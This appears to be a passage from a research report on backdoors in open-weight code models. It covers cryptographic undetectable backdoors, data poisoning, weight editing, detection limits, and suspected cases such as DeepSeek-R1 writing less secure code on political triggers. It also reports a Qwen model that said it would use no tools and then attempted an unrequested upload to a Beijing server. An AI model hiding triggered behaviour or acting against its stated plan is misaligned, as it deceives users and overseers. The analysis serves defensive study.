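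Hughes and colleagues assume that the examiner has no training data, partly because an attacker inside the developer could delete the poisoned samples after the run. Deletion leaves a trace if the developer recorded a checksum of the dataset before training, because the altered copy will no longer match it. An outside attacker can't delete the samples from the copy the developer has already collected.

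A search is most useful if an outsider or an insider poisoned the data, because the developer then has a reason to look. If the developer is the attacker, outside auditors would need enough access to check that the data they receive is the data that went into the model.

### Goldwasser's undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to prove that some backdoors are impossible to detect. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

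"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs rely on standard assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

One of their constructions can backdoor any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. An input activates the backdoor only if it contains the equivalent of a valid digital signature. Without the signing key, an examiner who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes the examiner sees only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't cover one who can read the weights.

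The other constructions remain undetectable even if the examiner has all the weights and training data. They apply to two simple kinds of classifier, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random features. Training these classifiers begins with a large set of random numbers. The attacker secretly chooses numbers that only look random, then trains normally on the standard data. For random Fourier features, detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption. For the one-layer networks, it would require finding a hidden pattern in random data.

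These proofs don't show that the three practical routes are undetectable. They cover models far simpler than a code model, which has many trained layers and writes text. In the strongest result, the attacker changes only the random starting numbers, not the data or the training procedure. Weight editing changes finished weights, while fine-tuning and pretraining poisoning add data, and none of the three has a proof of undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because earlier researchers had developed statistical methods for finding it.

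The definition also makes the examiner's task harder than checking a republished model. The examiner has to distinguish a backdoored model from all the models that honest training could have produced. If a republisher started from a public release, the examiner can compare the suspect model with that release and see any change to the weights.

If the proofs' assumptions hold, no scanner that runs in reasonable time could certify every possible model as free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss remedies that don't depend on detection, such as having the trainer prove that training followed an agreed procedure. For their strongest backdoor constructions, someone else would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or the trainer would have to prove that it drew them honestly.

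### A limit on what poisoned data can hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether poisoned data could teach a model to recognize triggers by a rule that only the attacker can work out, and proves a result that favors the examiner.

If training on m labeled examples, some with the trigger and some without, produces a working backdoor, then the model has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. An examiner with m similar examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If no efficient procedure could learn the rule, the attacker's training would have failed too.

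Kaneko tested this on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. Both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded when the model could learn the rule, but did no better than chance when the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

The difficulty for an examiner is getting the m labeled examples. The weights don't include them, and an examiner who has never seen the trigger may have none. An auditor with the poisoned training data has the examples the proof requires, as does a developer who has recovered enough triggered prompts after an attack. The result concerns only reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

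It also leaves out changes written directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built a backdoor that way with a key that can stay hidden. In principle, a skilled republisher could therefore make a trigger that nobody else could reconstruct, but an examiner with the clean base model would still see that the weights had changed.

### Traces by route and examiner

In the table below, "tested" means someone ran an experiment on that kind of change, "inferred" means the answer follows from how the method works, and "unknown" means there is no direct evidence. Fine-tuning has separate rows for fixed triggers and context triggers because their results differ so much. The only experiments in the table that used code models or coding tasks are those on BadSeek, the insecure-code tests of Microsoft's scanner, and Wang and colleagues' test of data cleaning.

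| Route | Weights alone | Weights and a clean base model | Training data and records as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | Tested for single facts: Youssef and colleagues reversed 63–94.5% of edits. Unknown for triggered backdoors. | Inferred: subtraction shows which matrices changed but not why. | Inferred: few examples to find, but records may show an unexplained change to the weights. |
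| Single-layer training | Tested once: BadSeek revealed its hidden instruction when asked. Unknown for Microsoft's scanner. | Tested once: Shankar saw a difference but could not interpret it. Inferred: only one layer differs. | Inferred: the altered prompts would reveal the backdoor, but only the publisher may have them. |
| Fine-tuning, fixed trigger | Tested: Microsoft's scanner found 41 of 47 backdoors. | Tested: Khilar found the trigger in small models by comparing several fine-tunes. | Tested: data cleaning missed small numbers of poisoned examples. Inferred: a search for a known trigger would find them. |
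| Fine-tuning, context trigger | Tested once: Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorized examples. | Tested: related prompts helped expose four backdoors, none in code. | Inferred: the poisoned examples show the condition if the auditor recognizes them. |
| Pretraining poisoning | Unknown. | Inferred: works only with a version from before the poisoning, which outsiders rarely have. | Inferred: the documents are searchable. Unknown how often a search without a known trigger would succeed. |

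## Observations of released models

Researchers ran the detection experiments on backdoors that they or other teams had planted for study. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a publisher planted a coding backdoor in released weights to use against real users. Confirmation would require a hidden behavior that others can reproduce and evidence that the publisher planted it deliberately, such as training data, internal records or an admission.

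US officials fear that Chinese models could contain backdoors that leak users' information, but this "has never been established with any solid evidence", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its own weight-editing method, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

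Synacktiv describes malicious models on Hugging Face that could give an attacker remote access as soon as someone loaded them. These models had malware in their files rather than backdoors in their weights.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Mithril Security made PoisonGPT by using ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. People sometimes cite PoisonGPT as a real attack, as Mada did in AISLE's post. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original model's by only 0.1%, but this is weak evidence that the edit was well hidden, because ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landing.

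Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the PoisonGPT upload a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". Mithril Security was developing a product to prove where models come from, and its article invited readers to join the waiting list. The model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it did not disclose the false fact edited into the model. Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Mithril Security's chief executive was "pretty sure" these users knew about the edit, but this was a guess.

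Mithril Security uploaded an altered model to a misleading address, where strangers could have downloaded it. But the company disclosed the edit itself, the model had no trigger, and its false answer had nothing to do with code. The case shows that someone could put such a model on a hub, but it is not evidence that a hostile publisher has done so. BadSeek is even further from an attack, since Shankar labeled its weights as backdoored.

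### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented suspicion about a released model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The US security company tested the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, running the released weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app or paid service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. In the system prompt, they told the model it was an assistant that generates code. Most of the 121 versions of this prompt also included details irrelevant to the task: whom the code was for, where that organization was based, or both. The model answered every task five times under each version, which gave 250 responses per version and 30,250 in total.

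Another language model scored the security of each response from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the responses in the same way, and the language model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable programs in 250. At the 19% baseline rate, roughly 70% of the vulnerable programs in the Tibet test would have been expected without the added description. By comparison, the insecure-code backdoors in Microsoft's scanner tests raised the rate of vulnerable code to about 90%.

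CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. If both published rates come from 250 independent responses, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.8 points and narrowly passes the usual 5% test. With 120 altered prompts compared with the baseline, about six would pass that test by chance even if the additions had no effect, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. A consistent pattern across several political terms would be much stronger evidence than one high rate, but CrowdStrike gives an exact rate for only one.

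The Tibet comparison also changes two things, because the baseline prompt mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A prompt about an industrial control system with no location would have isolated the effect of mentioning Tibet.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe vulnerabilities, and in the published example anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of flaws in either set, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

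### Explanations for the less secure code

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code could be a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and a model trained to comply might learn negative associations with certain groups and then behave worse in general when a prompt mentions them. CrowdStrike relates this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behavior in unrelated areas.

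The model's refusals give this explanation some support. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning. There was no outside filter, so the refusals came from the weights. Training evidently made the model's behavior depend on these words, but the insecure code could still have another cause.

One addition to CrowdStrike's prompts described an organization run by the Islamic State, which could help check whether negative associations lead to bad code. If they do, that addition should have made the code worse too, perhaps also in the Western models that CrowdStrike tested. The company does not publish the rates of bad code for that prompt.

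Irrelevant context, political or not, might also make code less secure. *SecDrift* (2026) tested prompts that named the sector the code was for. Vulnerability rates differed consistently between models, from 11.6% to 16.1% among those that reliably returned code, but naming a sector had no consistent effect. This is some evidence against a general effect of irrelevant wording, though the name of an industry is far less loaded than the name of a banned religious movement.

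In *SecDrift*, DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of prompts, which helps explain its low vulnerability rate there. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its rates include refused requests. Since 45% of the Falun Gong requests were refused, including or excluding them could change the result considerably.

A deliberate backdoor remains possible, but it would be a poor one, because the model usually wrote secure code with the political words present and often wrote insecure code without them. A publisher might accept a weak effect because it is easier to deny, but by that reasoning almost any small difference could count as evidence of sabotage.

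CrowdStrike found similar and often larger differences in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This suggests that such an association can pass into another developer's model through ordinary training data. A model's behavior doesn't always transfer this way. Semafor reports that a model the company CTGT trained on answers from the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, whereas the DeepSeek model had denied the evidence.

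### Suspicions raised in 2026

In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, with prompts that presented the user as working for different countries' organizations (Help Net Security, *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, 2026). Qwen3-Coder's code had about 130% more vulnerabilities when the user seemed to work for the US government. According to Fox News, the increase was 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, while Kimi K2.5 hardly changed. Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, and Claude's code became more secure with the US government prompts.

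The 130% increase is in the number of vulnerabilities, so longer or more elaborate programs might account for part of it. A common instruction to all four Chinese developers is also an unlikely explanation, because the results vary widely. Booz Allen (2026) acknowledges that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion of vulnerabilities, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends that the US ban the Chinese models it tested.

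Secondhand accounts can make this evidence look stronger than it is. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, wrongly includes Kimi K2.5 among the models that produced significantly more vulnerable code. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated. Counting such entries as attacks would treat suspicions as confirmed cases.

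In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had tried to upload a small test file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote that it would use no tools, then examined the machine it was running on and attempted the upload, which failed because the test environment had no internet connection. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere said the behavior could be a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate attempt to "call home", and that nobody outside Alibaba could tell which.

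Outside researchers favored the explanation that the uploads were a remnant of training. AI companies train agents in thousands of simulated environments, and if Alibaba's environments stored files on its own servers, the model could have learned to do the same. The Beijing address is therefore consistent with either a training remnant or a backdoor. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Either a trigger or an occasional error might explain such a low rate, and Cohere had not identified a condition that reliably caused the uploads.

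Critics also objected that Cohere had investigated by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address, which could steer it towards an upload. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such a prompt, and it released its records. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, one skeptic who read them accepted that the model invents suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor. Cohere sells its own models to governments, so it could benefit from distrust of free Chinese ones.

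### What official examiners tested

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to help evaluate foreign AI for "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Such an evaluation could help settle these questions, but the results CAISI has published since then are mostly about other questions.

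In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered performance, cost, adoption, political narratives and two kinds of security test. One measured how easily users could get around the models' refusals, and the other measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow those instructions. Hijacking works through the input and doesn't require a backdoor in the weights.

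CAISI reported on the ability, censorship and adoption of Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI (2026) reported on the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered more security questions, including the model's skill at cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so it had the access that Microsoft's scanner requires. But its software benchmarks scored code by the test cases it passed, and a program with an added vulnerability could pass them all. Britain's AISI also tested how well GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could carry out cyberattacks.

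These agencies have not reported searching for hidden triggers in any of these models. They may have done so in secret, but a user deciding whether to trust a model can't rely on unpublished results. A good score for ability or resistance to hijacking doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors.

More official testing may not follow soon. In August 2026, the White House told US companies that its new voluntary testing program would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In November, the chairmen of two congressional committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems after a seven-month investigation. They warned of future functions that ordinary security tests might miss. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes findings about widespread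 use, dependence and the copying of US models' abilities, but no confirmed backdoor.

### What the absence of confirmed cases supports

Suppose B backdoored code models are in circulation, and each has a probability d that someone will find its backdoor and publicly confirm it. The expected number of confirmed cases is B × d. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Mada's false triggers, finding no cases is compatible with an expected number of up to about 3, so

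B ≤ 3/d

There are probably no more than six backdoored models if investigators would expose half of them, but there could be 3,000 if investigators would expose only one in a thousand. Nobody has measured this fraction, d, so the lack of known cases could mean that backdoors are very rare, that investigators are bad at finding them, or both.

The value of d also depends on the backdoor. A popular model that added the same strange line to many users' programs would probably attract attention quickly, but one that weakened code only for one organization might never be noticed. Scanning may not help much with the second kind, because Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed outputs, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence against crude, widespread backdoors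 than against narrow ones.

The malicious files on Hugging Face show that some attackers already use model hubs, so a shortage of willing attackers is a weak explanation for the lack of confirmed backdoors in weights. But malware in a file gives an attacker immediate access without training a model, which could make backdooring the weights unattractive. Such malware is also easier to detect than a backdoor in the weights, so it would make up most of the known cases even if both kinds of attack were common.

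A high rate of insecure code doesn't show that someone deliberately backdoored a model. Ordinary mistakes in public code, political training, poisoned examples and a direct edit could all produce the same 27% vulnerability rate. Finding the problem in a republished model but not in its base model would show that the later changes caused it, but not whether the republisher meant to do harm or had unknowingly trained on bad examples. The measured rate matters to a company choosing a code model in either case, because an accidental vulnerability is as exploitable as a planted one.
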